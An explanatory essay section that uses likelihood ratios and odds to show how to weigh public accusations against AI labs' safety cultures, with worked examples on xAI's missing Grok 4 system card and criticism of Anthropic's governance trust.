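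Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the lab's culture is poor. Suppose also that researchers at rival labs would publicly accuse a lab with a poor culture 40% of the time, and a lab with an acceptable culture 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 40 divided by 20, or 2.

In a hypothetical group of 100 such labs, 30 have a poor culture, and rivals accuse 12 of them. The other 70 have an acceptable culture, and rivals accuse 14 of those. So 12 of the 26 accused labs, or 46%, have a poor culture. The accusation raises the reader's estimate from 30% to 46%, but the lab is still slightly more likely than not to have an acceptable culture.

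A quicker method is to write the starting chance as odds, 30 to 70, and multiply the first number by the likelihood ratio of 2. That gives odds of 60 to 70, which is a 46% chance (60 out of 130). Further evidence multiplies the first number again by its own likelihood ratio.

Of the same 100 labs, rivals don't accuse 74, and 18 of those (24%) have a poor culture. A reader who raises his estimate of the chance that a lab has a poor culture when rivals accuse it should therefore lower that estimate a little when they don't. People rarely do this, so over time they become too suspicious of everyone.

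### Second critics and double counting

If a second researcher independently accuses the same lab, and his accusation also has an assumed ratio of 2, the odds become 120 to 70 and the estimate rises to 63%. His accusation is independent if he has his own evidence and would have been just as likely to speak if the first critic had kept quiet. Accusations from a researcher who tested the model and another who used to work at the lab might be independent.

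Most second critics have read the first post or are reacting to the same event, so their accusations aren't independent evidence. Their agreement is still some evidence, because a careful person with a reputation to protect has looked at the complaint and chosen to repeat it. If the second accusation mostly echoes the first and we assume a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for it, the two together bring the estimate to only 51%.

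Barak's thread mostly repeated earlier criticism, so it provided little independent evidence. Like Marks, he complained about the missing system card, and his examples of dangerous advice matched those in the LessWrong post, though his remarks about the companions were his own. The news stories that followed should count for almost nothing, because reporters would have covered two well-known researchers attacking Musk's company whether or not the researchers were right.

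A confirmed fact can be much stronger evidence than an accusation. Suppose a lab with a poor culture would release a major model without a safety report 80% of the time, and a lab with an acceptable culture 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 8, so the missing report alone would raise a reader's estimate of the probability that the lab has a poor culture from 30% to 77%.

The accusations were about the missing report, which the reader has already counted as evidence. Given that the report was missing, they add weight only to the extent that they were more likely under a poor safety culture than an acceptable one. A researcher at a rival lab may well complain about a flagship model with no safety report, whatever the culture behind it. If he would do so 60% of the time when the culture is poor and 50% of the time when it is acceptable, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2.

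| Evidence | Assumed ratios | Odds | Chance of a poor culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30 to 70 | 30% |
| One accusation | 2 | 60 to 70 | 46% |
| Two independent accusations | 2 and 2 | 120 to 70 | 63% |
| One accusation and an echo | 2 and 1.2 | 72 to 70 | 51% |
| Missing report | 8 | 240 to 70 | 77% |
| Missing report and an accusation about it | 8 and 1.2 | 288 to 70 | 80% |
| The same, with the accusation at full weight | 8 and 2 | 480 to 70 | 87% |
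| Missing report and two accusations, all at full weight | 8, 2 and 2 | 960 to 70 | 93% |

Once the reader has checked the fact, the accusation adds about three percentage points. Counting everything at full weight double counts the evidence and gives 93%, although the reader has learned little beyond the fact that one document is missing. This error is hard to notice because each new critic seems to provide new evidence.

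Marks may still have helped readers by pointing out the missing report, which many people would not otherwise have known to look for. But once they have looked, the evidence is the report's absence, and it would be just as strong if an anonymous account or a hostile chief executive had pointed it out.

### Changing the assumptions

The result depends most on how often acceptable labs fail to publish. An assumption of 10% looks optimistic for mid-2025, given the recent lapses at Google and OpenAI. If acceptable labs skip or delay the report 30% of the time, the ratio drops from 8 to about 2.7 and the estimate is only 53%. People who disagree about how damning xAI's omission was may mainly be assuming different values for this rate, which outsiders can estimate from the labs' past releases.

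The estimate also depends on how often labs with a poor safety culture leave out the report. Publishing is one of the easier parts of safety work, so a careless company can learn to do it. If only 40% of labs with a poor culture leave out the report, and 10% of acceptable labs still do, the ratio is 4 and the estimate is 63%. California's law has probably lowered both percentages since January 2026. A missing report should now surprise readers more than it did when publishing was voluntary, and a report that appears on time is less reassuring.

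The starting point also makes a large difference.

| Assumed starting chance | After one accusation (ratio 2) | After a missing report (ratio 8) | After both (ratios 8 and 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 47% | 52% |
| 30% | 46% | 77% | 80% |
| 60% | 75% | 92% | 94% |

A reader could reasonably have started with a high probability for xAI because the Future of Life Institute gave it a D. But that grade partly reflected how little xAI published, so a reader who starts at 60% because of the grade and then multiplies the odds by 8 for the missing Grok 4 report counts some of the same behaviour twice, even if this is the first accusation they consider.

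A critic's motive affects the ratio between how likely he is to make the accusation if the lab's culture is poor and how likely he is to make it if the culture is fine. A critic who strongly dislikes a competitor might attack it 90% of the time if its culture were poor and 80% of the time if it were fine. His ratio is barely above 1, so his accusation raises a reader's estimate that the culture is poor from 30% to 33%. A critic who rarely comments on other labs might do so 10% of the time if the culture were poor and 2% if it were fine. His ratio is 5, and his accusation raises the same estimate to 68%. Both critics may own stock in a competing company. A conflict of interest weakens an accusation to the extent that it makes the critic speak regardless of the facts, so readers can learn more from his record of when he speaks and when he stays silent than from who employs him. The experiments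 on interest and disclosure don't provide a ratio to use here.

The percentages come from invented inputs, and safety culture is not simply poor or acceptable, so nobody should tell a journalist that there is a 77% chance that a lab's culture is poor. The method is still useful for comparing pieces of evidence and for catching double counting, and those lessons hold over a wide range of inputs. A reader who disagrees with the result also has to say which assumption is wrong, which is usually a better argument than one about whether the critic is biased.

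### Grok 4's missing card and Anthropic's trust

The same post can have very different likelihood ratios for different claims. Marks wrote that xAI had launched Grok 4 without any documentation of its safety testing. Suppose a reader initially saw a 50% chance that xAI had published a system card, and that Marks had a 30% chance of writing the post if there was no card but only a 0.3% chance if there was one, because a false claim would have been easy to expose. The likelihood ratio is then 100, and the reader should be 99% sure that there was no card.

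The reader could then have checked the claim. Nolan reported that there was no card, as did *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an account of the model's performance and design. These reports settled the claim, so readers no longer had to rely on Marks's word.

His post was much weaker evidence on whether xAI had a poor safety culture. A reader who initially thought this 30% likely would raise that to somewhere between 53% and 77% because of the missing system card, depending on how forgiving the reader is about other labs' lapses. The post adds a few percentage points. The missing safety tests for earlier versions of Grok are only partly new evidence, since a single decision not to bother with system cards would explain all the omissions. The later verdicts on the Grok 4 claims went mostly against xAI, but they rest on evidence that nobody could have used in July 2025.

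Achiam's remark that Anthropic's governance was untested was fair, but readers mainly want to know whether the trust would stand up to Anthropic's management or shareholders. He would have been about as likely to make the remark whether the trust would hold or collapse, since it was untested either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so the remark should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether the trust would hold.

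*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports on a Harvard Law paper about companies that gave guardians of a mission the power to override investors. By Gioino's count, only three for-profit businesses have ever done this. One ended in "spectacular failure", one has already been through one crisis, and the third, Anthropic, had just filed to sell shares to the public. The first two are evidently Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, and OpenAI.

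That is two failures in two serious tests. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, adds one to the number of failures and two to the number of tests, which gives a three in four chance that the next test fails. The formula assumes no prior view and similar cases, but an ice cream brand inside a multinational is not much like an AI company, so three in four is too strong a conclusion. The precedents are still a better reason to worry about Anthropic's trust than Achiam's remark is. They reflect just as badly on OpenAI, which employed Achiam when he made it. He has since left, and anything he says about Anthropic now comes from a former employee of a competitor. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, from the summer of 2026, includes his farewell message.

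### Questions to ask about a post

Most readers will never calculate a likelihood ratio for a post on X, but they can ask the questions the ratio depends on.

- Which parts can a stranger check? Check those first. If they are true, rely on the facts and stop giving the critic credit for having said them.
- What exactly is the accusation evidence for? A missing report, a badly behaved model and a careless company are three different claims, and the critic may have proved only one.
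- How does the critic know? He may have read a public document, used the product, run a private test or worked at the lab. If he doesn't say, assume that he has seen what everyone else has.
- Would he have written the same thing if the lab's culture were fine? Look at what he said when his own employer, or a lab he admires, did something similar.
- How often do reasonably careful labs do this? An omission that half the industry is guilty of says little about any one company.
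- Does a second critic bring evidence of his own? If he cites the same document or the same screenshots, treat the two as roughly one critic.
- What has the accused lab said, and could it easily have proved the critic wrong? Silence about a document that the lab could post in a minute is more telling than silence about its employees' attitudes.
- What would have lowered your opinion of the critic's own lab by the same amount? If nothing comes to mind, you may have made up your mind before reading the post.
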